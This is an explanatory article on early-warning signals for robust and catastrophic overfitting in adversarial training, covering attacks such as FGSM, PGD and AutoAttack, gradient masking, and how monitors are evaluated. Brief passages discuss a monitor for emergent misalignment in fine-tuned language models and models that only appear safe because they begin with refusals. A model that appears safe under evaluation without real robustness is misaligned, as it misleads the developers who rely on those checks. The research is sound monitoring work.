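# Early-warning indicators of robust overfitting and loss of adversarial robustness during training

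## Two ways a model loses robustness during training

Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting are two ways a neural network can lose its resistance to adversarial examples during training. An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that an attacker has altered too slightly to matter to a person but enough to make the network misclassify it. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered inputs instead of clean ones. This gives networks a good deal of accuracy under attack, but they can lose it before training ends. In robust overfitting the resistance declines over many epochs (passes through the training data), while in catastrophic overfitting it collapses within an epoch or two, often to almost nothing.

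Either failure can leave a developer with a model that seems safer than it is. Researchers have therefore looked for early-warning indicators, quantities measurable during training that change before the model loses robustness. Candidates include accuracy under attack on held-out images, the agreement between gradients at neighbouring points, the curvature of the loss and the movement of the weights. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and much more of it concerns the sudden collapse than the slow decline.

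### Adversarial training and the attacks behind it

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ so as to make the loss ℓ small, the loss being a number that grows as the network's output f_θ(x) departs from the correct label y. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point in the neighbourhood of each training example. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write this as a min-max problem. The inner part is the worst loss that an allowed perturbation δ can cause on a single example:

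$$L(\theta; x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta), y)$$

The outer part is the search for weights that make the total of these worst losses over the training data as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The set Δ contains the perturbations that the attacker may use. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ bound ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which lets each pixel value change by at most ε. The usual ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ2 bound instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

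The outer minimisation is ordinary training. The inner maximisation is the hard part, because nobody can solve it exactly for a network of useful size. Wong and colleagues managed an exact calculation only for small networks that classify handwritten digits, and only at the smaller of the two bounds they tried. In practice an attack supplies an approximate answer. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

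$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y))$$

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because it approximates the loss as linear. If the loss were linear in the image within the allowed region, a perturbation δ would raise it by g·δ, where g is the input gradient, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The largest increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values in g, reached when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient. FGSM therefore solves the inner problem exactly for a linear loss, but its solution can get worse the more the loss curves within the region.

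Projected gradient descent (PGD) allows for the bending by taking several smaller steps of size α. It recomputes the gradient after each one and clips the result back into the allowed region:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)),\ -\epsilon,\ \epsilon\big)$$

PGD-10 is the attack with ten such steps. It often begins from a random point in the region, and a thorough evaluation repeats it from several starting points. Each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so training with PGD is slow, and people use FGSM instead to save time. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Wong and colleagues needed about 69 minutes to train a network with seven-step PGD and about 12 minutes with FGSM, using the same techniques to speed up both.

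Final evaluations usually rely on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists the four as two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes (APGD), a targeted attack called FAB, and Square. Square searches by trial and error without gradients, so it can succeed where gradients mislead the other three.

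Measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, depends on the attack used. An attack finds some perturbation in Δ, but not necessarily the worst one. The loss it reaches is therefore at most the true maximum, and the measured accuracy is at least the true robust accuracy. The overestimate can be large when the network shows gradient masking, which means that the gradients near an input are a poor guide to nearby misclassified points.

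In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a benchmark for fast adversarial training, PGD-50 ranked two methods in the wrong order, even though it is not a weak attack. On CIFAR-10, a method called SSAT reached 51.46% accuracy against PGD-50, while ordinary PGD training reached 46.31%. Under AutoAttack, SSAT fell to 38.33% and PGD training only to 44.33%.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, practitioners often train for as long as the budget permits, since test accuracy tends to hold steady or improve even after the network fits its training data perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that longer adversarial training can make robust test accuracy worse. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of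 each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, reached its low of 43.2% shortly after the first drop. It then climbed, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling. This combination is called robust overfitting, and the robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy on test data.

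The effect also appeared under the ℓ2 bound and on SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes), and ImageNet (a much larger collection of full-sized photographs).

| Dataset | Bound | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
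| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Rice and colleagues got it by continuing to train a published model whose earlier schedule they could not establish. The curve is also noisy, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. A second ImageNet model, under an ℓ2 bound, went from 63.0% to 94.8%, but the paper gives inconsistent values for the bound.

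On CIFAR-10, robustness starts to decline at almost the same time as the learning rate first drops. Rice and colleagues tested whether the sudden drop was the cause by replacing it with gentler schedules, including a linear decrease, a cosine curve and a staircase of small reductions over 500 epochs. The test curves became smoother, but the models still overfit, and the lowest error was higher under every gentler schedule than under the sudden drop. On SVHN, where training began at a learning rate of 0.01, robust error started to rise before any drop, after the ninth epoch in the ℓ2 run. They suggest that overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it. If so, the timing of the first drop helps predict when overfitting will start on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN.

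Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting at every width of Wide ResNet they tried. Wider versions reached lower robust error, both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between the two was always large. TRADES, a training method that weighs clean accuracy against robust accuracy, also overfit on CIFAR-10, where its robust error rose from a best of 45.0% to 50.6% at the end. The one clear exception was a smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on its default schedule of 100 epochs, which showed no decline. They thought this was probably because the short schedule ended before overfitting set in and a small network has less capacity to overfit.

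The severity of overfitting also depends on the size of the allowed perturbation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 runs at bounds of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Overfitting is more severe at the larger bounds and fairly mild at 2/255, so a signal tuned at 8/255 may have little to detect at 2/255.

### Catastrophic overfitting

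For years researchers regarded FGSM training as a dead end, because the resulting networks resisted FGSM and nothing else. Wong and colleagues set out to show that the method could work, and in doing so they identified how it fails. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255 and then attacked it with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points. Only the details of the single training step differed between these runs:

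| FGSM step used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the clean image, size 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| From a random point in the region, size 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| From a random point in the region, size 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| From a random point in the region, size 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy differs by at most about two points across the four networks, so it can't be used to tell which ones have failed. The networks that score zero had some robustness earlier in training. Wong and colleagues report that a reasonably robust network can lose all robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs, which they named catastrophic overfitting. In Pan's recent rerun of plain FGSM training, accuracy against PGD-10 on held-out validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next, and more frequent checkpoints showed that the drop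 occurred within about 75 batches.

The training log doesn't reveal the collapse because it records only loss and accuracy on the FGSM examples generated during training, and perhaps accuracy on clean images. These figures stay steady or improve during the collapse. When Wong and colleagues stopped the first run in the table just before it collapsed, the network had 71.14% clean accuracy and 38.86% robust accuracy. Without early stopping, it finished with 85.18% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. A developer who saw only the clean accuracy would have thought the run was going well, although part of that gain came from more training.

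Wong and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety in the training examples. A full step from the clean image changes each pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, or by nothing where the gradient is zero, so a network can learn to resist those particular patterns and remain vulnerable to the values in between. The oversized step of 16/255 has the same result because it pushes every pixel to the edge of the region or past it, wherever the pixel started, and clipping returns any that overshoot to the edge. They also ran PGD against collapsed networks and found that its perturbations tended to lie further inside the region than they do for healthy networks, which supports this explanation.

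A random start does not reliably prevent collapse, however. Rice and colleagues used the step of 10/255, the best in the table, with their own 200-epoch schedule, and the network eventually collapsed. They had to cut the step to 7/255 to prevent it. Varied starting points appear to make the collapse less likely or to postpone it, so a method that looks safe over 30 epochs may fail over 200.

A collapsed network can pass a PGD check if the attack is too weak. In Pan's experiments, accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86% after the collapse, while PGD-10 was breaking the same network. Pan counts a collapse as catastrophic overfitting only if validation accuracy against PGD-10 falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy against FGSM remains above 30%. The FGSM condition excludes runs in which training has failed altogether.

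### Telling the two apart

Rice and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting by where the damage is visible. Catastrophic overfitting shows up on the training images under a PGD attack, because the network has adapted to one weak attack rather than to the images. Robust overfitting shows up only on images the network has not trained on, because robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising under the attack used in training.

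| | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Many epochs | An epoch or two, sometimes a fraction of one |
| Usual training method | Multi-step PGD, but also FGSM and TRADES | Single-step methods such as FGSM |
| Clean test accuracy | Varies; slightly up on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ | Usually rises |
| Accuracy against the training attack, training images | Rises | Stays high |
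| Accuracy against the training attack, unseen images | Falls | Stays high |
| Accuracy against PGD, training images | Rises | Falls to near zero |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to the slow failure. In Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run, clean test error fell from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, while robust error rose by eight points. Clean error instead rose by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 under the ℓ2 bound and by 13.5 points in the ImageNet run under ℓ∞.

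A network can avoid the sudden failure and still lose robustness slowly. With the step size cut to 7/255, the FGSM run described above never collapsed, but its robust test error rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of training. Anyone who trains with a single-step attack for long enough has to monitor for both problems. Checking training batches is enough to detect a collapse, but it would not have revealed this rise in test error.

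### How common the failures are now

Catastrophic overfitting is still a problem in single-step training, but it is hard to determine how often it happens. The best source is Pan and Yao's benchmark, which covers 21 methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Nearly all are single-step methods, but the benchmark also includes PGD training, with and without weight averaging, and "free" adversarial training for comparison. Pan and Yao ran each method for 100 epochs with three random seeds. They report averages and spreads, but not how often runs collapsed.

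Some of the spreads suggest that a run collapsed. ELLE, a method that penalises departures from local linearity, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. If two of the three runs agreed, those figures would fit two robust networks at about 47% and one collapsed network at about 3%. Pan and Yao take the spread as a sign that ELLE is susceptible to catastrophic overfitting, and they say the same of FGSM with a random start, which had a standard deviation of 5.33 points.

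A small spread, however, is weak evidence that training was stable. The benchmark lists plain FGSM training at 37.28% with a standard deviation of 0.30, but when Pan repeated the training under the same protocol, it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds. The final scores do not show such collapses because of two practices that are sensible for producing a usable model. The benchmark evaluates a running average of the weights, which lags behind the weights themselves, and it keeps the checkpoint that did best against PGD-10 on the validation images.

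The benchmark's epoch-by-epoch curves are more informative. Pan found 11 collapsed runs in them for CIFAR-10, and 9 that could be recovered for CIFAR-100. If the search covered all 63 runs per dataset (three seeds of 21 methods), roughly one in six CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Pan does not say how many curves it covered, however, and the collapses surely cluster in the weaker methods. Even a new single-step method that Pan put together in 2026 collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs until he added a safeguard.

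People accept the risk because the good single-step methods are fast and nearly as robust as multi-step training. In the benchmark, the best published single-step method on CIFAR-10, NuAT, reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack after about 49 minutes of training, compared with 50.49% after 117 minutes for PGD training with weight averaging. The real time saving may be smaller, because a developer who has to search for a stable step size also spends time on failed runs. *SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast method, argues that many existing ones require a lot of hidden tuning, often to deal with instabilities such as catastrophic overfitting.

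No comparable count exists for robust overfitting, but it looks more like a normal result of long adversarial training than an occasional failure. Rice and colleagues found it to some degree in every combination of dataset, bound and training method in their main results. Six years later, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode, names sharp loss landscapes and memorisation as key factors, and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

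A similar pattern occurs outside small image classifiers. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the possible classes. Adversarial prompt tuning freezes CLIP's weights and trains only a few vectors that replace the wording of the description. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with PGD at ε = 4/255, the robust loss on the classes used in training stayed stable throughout, including on test images, but the robust loss on other classes rose as training went on, and the gap between robust and clean loss on those classes widened.

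Chen and colleagues call this robust generalization overfitting and distinguish it from the failure that Rice and colleagues described, in which test loss rises on the training classes. They attribute robust generalization overfitting to shortcuts, which are features that separate the training classes well under attack but do not help distinguish other classes. In a two-dimensional example they built, the shortcut separates the training classes twice as widely as the meaningful feature does, but points the wrong way for the new classes. Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning relied on the shortcut and had 0% robustness on the new classes. The example shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that it explains the CLIP result. Monitoring held-out images from the training classes is enough to detect ordinary robust overfitting, but would have given no warning in the CLIP case.

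Developers also use adversarial training to keep language models from complying with harmful requests that an attacker has reworded or padded with extra text. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a measurement problem in this setting rather than a decline during training. A model that begins every answer with a refusal looks perfectly safe under ordinary evaluation, even if it could not recover once an unsafe answer had begun.

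## What counts as an early warning, and the baseline of measured robust accuracy

An early warning has to come before a model loses robustness, and it has to be rare in runs that stay robust. To test a signal for both, a researcher needs one rule for when robustness starts to fall and another for when the signal counts as a warning.

### Onset, alarm and lead time

The onset is the batch or epoch at which robust accuracy falls, according to a stated rule. The alarm is the first moment at which the monitored quantity crosses a threshold. Lead time is the difference between them:

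$$\text{lead time} = T_{\text{onset}} - T_{\text{alarm}}$$

A leading signal has a positive lead time, a coincident signal has a lead time near zero, and a lagging signal has a negative one. A miss is a run that loses robustness with no alarm before the onset. A false alarm is an alarm in a run that stays robust. Lead time, misses and false alarms mean little on their own. For example, an alarm that went off in the first epoch of every run would have no misses and the longest possible lead time, but it would be worthless because it would also go off in runs that stay robust.

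A monitor can be very accurate and still give no advance notice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a related problem, emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Every ten training steps, the monitor uses the model's internal activations to predict the share of misaligned answers, and flags the checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%. On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used for calibration, it missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones.

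Yet in the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the onset in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. The monitor probably scores so well because most checkpoints are far from the transition and so are easy to classify. Nghiem and colleagues think it is mainly useful for deciding, with little compute, which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

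Their results also show that the number of false alarms depends on whether one counts checkpoints or runs. All five wrongly flagged checkpoints came from runs that later became dangerous, so they are early warnings when counted by run. The count of runs matters more to someone deciding whether to stop training.

The threshold should be fixed before anyone looks at the runs used to test it, since a threshold chosen afterwards can be set to make the lead time look as long as possible. *Feature Lottery?* (2026), which is about how networks form concepts and not about adversarial training, tracks a ratio computed from a network's hidden states. In gradual cases, the ratio left its healthy path about eight epochs before the accuracy of the network's clusters did. But the thresholds were chosen afterwards and each condition had only one run, so *Feature Lottery?* cautions against quoting the figures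 as detection times. In one of the gradual cases, the early departure came before an improvement, so a developer who treated every departure as an alarm would have stopped a run that was getting better.

Published descriptions are often too vague to show whether a signal is leading, coincident or lagging. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes abnormal adversarial examples as closely tied to the onset of catastrophic overfitting. These are perturbed inputs whose loss the attack has lowered instead of raised. That description could fit any of the three classes, and distinguishing them requires plotting the signal and robust accuracy on the same fine time scale.

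### Dating a sudden collapse

For catastrophic overfitting, Pan's definition doubles as a rule for dating the onset from an ordinary training log. Let p_t be validation accuracy against PGD-10 after epoch t, in percent. The onset is the first epoch for which

$$p_{t-1} - p_t > 30 \quad \text{and} \quad p_{t+1},\ p_{t+2},\ p_{t+3} < 10,$$

while validation accuracy against FGSM stays above 30%.

The rule cannot serve as an alarm because it can label a collapse only after three more epochs of data. It also misses some failures a developer would care about. A network that lost 25 points in each of two successive epochs would not qualify, even if it ended at zero.

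The rule also dates the onset only to the end of an epoch. In Pan's setup, an epoch has about 383 batches, and the fall he tracked closely took about 75. If robustness disappears early in an epoch, the recorded onset can be up to 300 batches late. A signal measured every 50 batches could seem to lead the collapse when it actually followed it. Any claim of a lead shorter than an epoch therefore requires measuring robust accuracy as often as the signal.

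### Why the slow decline has no sharp onset

Robust overfitting has no comparable moment. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust test error rose by 8.2 points over roughly 100 epochs, an average of less than a tenth of a point per epoch. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points when measured on 1,000 images, and half a point on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Comparing two checkpoints on the same images is somewhat more precise because part of the error cancels, but the change from one epoch to the next is still far too small to detect, and the decline takes many epochs to stand out from the noise.

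The epoch with the lowest robust error could mark the onset of robust overfitting, but it is known only after later epochs have failed to beat it. Luck also partly determines where it falls, because the error curve is noisy. An experiment by Rice and colleagues shows how this can mislead. They added 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, to the CIFAR-10 training data. Robust error reached a low of 40.2% and averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs. This gap of 6.9 points is about as large as in their CIFAR-100 run, but they attribute most of it to large swings from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points at the end, rather than to a steady loss of robustness.

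The learning-rate schedule also affects when the best checkpoint occurs. With a cyclic schedule, in which the rate climbs to a maximum and then returns to zero, the best checkpoint came near the end of training. Rice and colleagues still saw overfitting in that run, but robust accuracy stopped improving instead of clearly falling. In a shorter FGSM run of 50 epochs, the cyclic schedule ended at 53.2% robust error, close to the 200-epoch schedule's best of 53.7%, and they saw no decline in robust accuracy. They had to choose the number of epochs carefully, because more epochs brought the overfitting back.

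A workable definition of onset for robust overfitting, the slow failure, would have to be something like "robust accuracy on held-out images has stayed three points below its best for ten epochs". These thresholds are arbitrary, and changing them could move the onset by many epochs. A warning five epochs before onset may therefore mean very little for robust overfitting, though the same lead would be impressive before a sudden collapse.

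### How false alarms add up

A monitor makes a decision at every check, so a small chance of error accumulates over a run. Suppose that a healthy run has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each epoch, and that the epochs are independent. The chance of getting through 100 epochs without an alarm is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which leaves

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

as the chance of at least one false alarm. A rule that sounds strict would stop about 63% of healthy runs. To bring the figure down to 5%, the chance per epoch would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

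Most alarms would then be false even if the monitor caught every collapse. If 17 in 100 runs collapse, roughly the rate in the benchmark of fast methods, the monitor would flag those 17 and about 53 of the 83 healthy runs, so only about one alarm in four would be correct.

Real epochs are not independent, because the weights change little between neighbouring epochs late in training. False alarms therefore tend to cluster, and the share of healthy runs with at least one would probably be lower than 63%. The calculation still shows why an error rate per checkpoint can't be used as an error rate per run.

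One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row before stopping a run. Under the same assumptions, this cuts the share of healthy runs stopped from 63% to about 1%, but it delays the response by one epoch. That delay hardly matters for robust overfitting, but a collapse that takes 75 batches would be over before anyone acted.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. Saving an extra checkpoint takes very little time or storage, so a developer who does only that can tolerate many false alarms. Ending the run gives up any improvement still to come. Missing a real loss of robustness can waste the whole run, and the harm can be worse if the developer releases the model without testing it again.

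### Predicting a fall is not the same as ranking models

Many papers support a signal by showing that it correlates with robustness across finished models. That correlation can hold even when the signal fails to predict changes in robustness within a single training run.

Rising clean accuracy is a poor early warning, even though very high clean accuracy can reasonably be treated as a bad sign in a finished model. On CIFAR-100, Pan and Yao found that the fast methods with the highest clean accuracy had some of the lowest scores under AutoAttack. SSAT had 66.79% clean accuracy and 18.83% under AutoAttack, and GAT had 65.52% and 22.06%. During training, though, clean accuracy also rises in healthy runs because the network is learning, so a warning based on that rise would give constant false alarms.

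PGD accuracy is an unreliable way to compare methods that differ in how much they mask their gradients, as the ranking of SSAT showed. A sudden drop below a run's own earlier score can still be informative, because the comparison involves a single method. Showing that a signal gives early warning requires repeated runs of the same setup, some that fail and some that don't, with the order of events recorded in each.

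### The signal to beat: robust accuracy on held-out images

The most direct way to detect a loss of robustness is to measure robustness during training. A developer sets aside some training images, attacks them with PGD after every epoch, and records the share the network still classifies correctly. Another signal is useful only if it appears earlier, takes less compute or is more reliable than this measurement.

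To test the method against robust overfitting, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-10, and used accuracy on the held-out images to choose a checkpoint. That checkpoint had 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint of the run, which they could identify only by looking at the test set. The validation curve followed the test curve closely throughout, so 1,000 images were enough to recover almost all of the lost robustness.

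None of the other remedies they tried did better when they trained the network to the end:

| Method | Robust test error at the end of training | Lowest robust test error during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Extra images labelled by another classifier | 47.1% | 40.2% |
| Cutout (masks random patches of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and labels) | 49.1% | 46.3% |
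| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |

For early stopping, the first figure is the error of the checkpoint it selected. Only the extra images clearly improved the best checkpoint, though some of that improvement may be luck, since 40.2% is the lowest point of the noisy curve described above.

Early stopping also changed how researchers compared training methods. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large improvement over ordinary PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on using a checkpoint from soon after the first drop in the learning rate. When they also picked the best checkpoint of ordinary PGD training, with the same architecture and attack, its robust error was 42.3%, so TRADES no longer had an advantage. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from checkpoints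 chosen on the test set.

The method restores weights saved before robustness declined, rather than forecasting the decline. That is enough for robust overfitting, because the decline is slow and saving checkpoints takes few resources. A signal that predicted the decline could save the training time spent after the best epoch, but it could hardly produce a better model than the saved one unless the developer used the warning to change how training continued.

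Completing the planned schedule and then choosing a checkpoint is safer than stopping as soon as held-out accuracy levels off. In the main CIFAR-10 run, a rule that stopped training before the first drop in the learning rate would have missed the best checkpoint.

Researchers still use the method six years later. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes attacking the validation images with PGD every epoch to decide when to stop, and using AutoAttack only on the finished models. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that Muon, a newer method for updating the weights, speeds up the early and middle stages of adversarial training but does not by itself eliminate late robust overfitting. The paper therefore also recommends early stopping on robust validation accuracy. For models that must resist attacks under several bounds at once, it advises measuring the share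 of images that survive all of them. Accuracy under one bound could hold steady while the network became vulnerable under another.

### A quick check on a training batch

Catastrophic overfitting is easier to detect, because it destroys PGD accuracy on the training images too. Wong and colleagues attacked a single batch of 128 training images with PGD-5, from one starting point, at the end of each epoch. A sudden drop in accuracy told them that the network had collapsed, and they kept the weights from before the drop. They used the check to rescue two kinds of FGSM training that otherwise ended with no robustness at all:

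| FGSM step | Robust accuracy without the check | With the check | Training time without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 from the clean image | 0.00% | 38.86% | 12.4 min | 7.9 min |
| 16/255 from a random point | 0.00% | 40.38% | 12.1 min | 8.8 min |

The check limits the damage but helps less than a more stable training method. The rescued networks are still less robust than the FGSM networks that never collapsed, the best of which reached 46.06%. This is probably partly because training stopped about two-thirds of the way through, before the learning rate had come down.

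A batch of 128 images gives a rough measurement. At an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is a little over four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to zero.

### What the checks cost

Neither paper reports the compute used by its check separately, but one can estimate it by counting passes through the network. If one unit is a forward and backward pass on one image, FGSM training takes two units per image, one for the attack and one for the weight update, and PGD-10 training takes eleven. Testing an image with PGD-10 takes ten units, plus a final forward pass small enough to ignore.

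| Check | Added to the cost of FGSM training | Added to the cost of PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 on 128 training images, once per epoch | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images, once per epoch | 10% | 2% |
| PGD-10 on 128 images, every 50 batches | 10% | 2% |
| PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images, every 50 batches | 78% | 14% |

Checking robust accuracy on held-out images also removes those images from training, here 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Most projects already run this check once per epoch. The benchmark by Pan and Yao holds out 1,000 images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from Tiny-ImageNet for choosing checkpoints.

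Because measuring robust accuracy takes compute, a better signal would help mainly in fast training. Someone who trains with PGD-10 can measure robust accuracy often without adding much to the training time. Someone who chose FGSM to save time loses most of that saving by measuring it precisely every 50 batches, although a rough check on a single batch is still practical. To be a useful alternative, another signal would have to need no computation beyond the training step, or change early enough to justify the extra computation.

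### Does held-out robust accuracy give any warning?

By definition, robust accuracy cannot fall before robust accuracy falls. It can still give some notice if a small dip comes before the main collapse. Pan measured this with the deficit, the best validation accuracy so far minus the current one:

$$g_t = \max_{s \le t} p_s - p_t$$

The deficit never exceeded 6.5 points in 600 epochs of healthy training with his own method, and it was at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse he observed. He set an alarm at 8 points and used it to trigger a reset of the weights. In one run the first abnormal dip was just under 10 points and a larger one followed an epoch later, so held-out accuracy provided about one epoch's warning of the larger fall. There was no such warning with plain FGSM training, because almost the whole fall came between one epoch and the next.

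The separation is encouraging but rests on little data. The 600 healthy epochs come from six runs of 100 epochs each. If none of six independent runs produces a false alarm, the true share of healthy runs that would produce one could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The gap between 6.5 and 9.6 points is also only about twice the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 images. Pan chose the threshold after seeing both groups, so it may separate new runs less cleanly.

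### The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy

A collapsed network resists FGSM but not PGD, so the gap between its accuracies under the two attacks is natural to monitor. Some gap is normal because PGD is the stronger attack. Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs and concluded that the gap is not a warning. An alarm set below 15 points would go off in those runs.

An alarm set well above 15 points would avoid this but give little advance warning. FGSM accuracy was already high before the collapse, so the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy widens mostly because PGD accuracy falls. The gap would therefore reach the threshold at about the same time as PGD accuracy collapses. Measuring the gap also takes slightly more compute than measuring PGD accuracy alone, because it requires both attacks.

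### When the measurement itself is wrong

In the cases described so far, measured robust accuracy has at worst given a late warning. In some other runs it gives no warning at all, because the network scores well under the attack used for monitoring but has little real robustness.

The simplest way to mismeasure robust accuracy is to use too weak an attack, such as the three-step PGD under which Pan's collapsed network scored 86%. Three steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the allowed 8/255, and after the collapse the gradients also point in directions that don't help the attack. The five-step check by Wong and colleagues detected the collapses in their experiments, but the number of steps needed probably varies with the training method and step size, so five may not be enough in other setups.

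PGD-10 can overstate robustness too. Pan describes a collapsed checkpoint with 43.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10, which is close to a healthy score, but 7.5% under AutoAttack. His results table gives 15.14% under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same run, though the checkpoint was not robust by either figure.

Checkpoint selection makes this error more likely, because the usual procedure keeps the epoch with the highest PGD-10 score. If masked gradients cause PGD-10 to fail in one epoch of a collapsed run, the procedure will choose that epoch. The same checkpoint had 74.0% accuracy under FGSM, so its FGSM–PGD gap was about 31 points, twice the size Pan saw in healthy runs. The gap is a poor early warning, but checking it could have raised doubts about this checkpoint before anyone released the model.

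Results for ELLE indicate that the problem is not confined to Pan's experiments. Its uneven AutoAttack scores suggest that one of three runs collapsed, but Pan and Yao report that the same runs averaged 50.74% under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points. If one run did collapse while the other two agreed, it would have scored about 47% under PGD-10 and about 3% under AutoAttack. The individual scores could show whether a run collapsed, but the averages already show that PGD-10 missed most of the difference between the runs.

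The hardest case is one of the two runs that collapsed when Pan trained his method without its safeguard. Its validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high to the end, at 59.2%, but its test accuracy was only 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes the discrepancy to memorisation of the validation distribution, and says that no statistic computed on validation images could reveal this kind of failure.

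That explanation is doubtful. The network never trained on the validation images, and chance cannot explain a difference of more than 30 points on a random sample of 1,000. The comparison also changes both the attack and the images, from PGD-10 on validation images to PGD-50 on test images. Pan does not report PGD-10 accuracy on the test set for this run. If it was also near 59%, the attack was too weak, and running PGD-50 on the validation images would have shown this. If it was near 25%, the validation images differed somehow from the test images, and the next step would be to check how the validation images were separated from the training data.

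Another clue was the network's clean accuracy on the test set, which was 92.6%, compared with just under 80% for the two runs that did not collapse. Clean accuracy is a poor warning sign within a single run, but a 13-point difference from otherwise identical runs would have been hard to overlook. It would not have shown when the collapse happened, and it requires at least one healthy run for comparison.

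This run also shows a weakness in the definition of onset. Its validation accuracy under PGD-10 never fell below 10%, so by Pan's rule it did not suffer catastrophic overfitting. A study that uses this rule to decide which runs failed will leave out the failures that validation accuracy cannot detect, so validation accuracy will appear to detect every failure. The same bias affects any signal judged against that onset. Counting the missed failures requires an independent test of the finished model, such as AutoAttack, which can reveal a collapse only after training.

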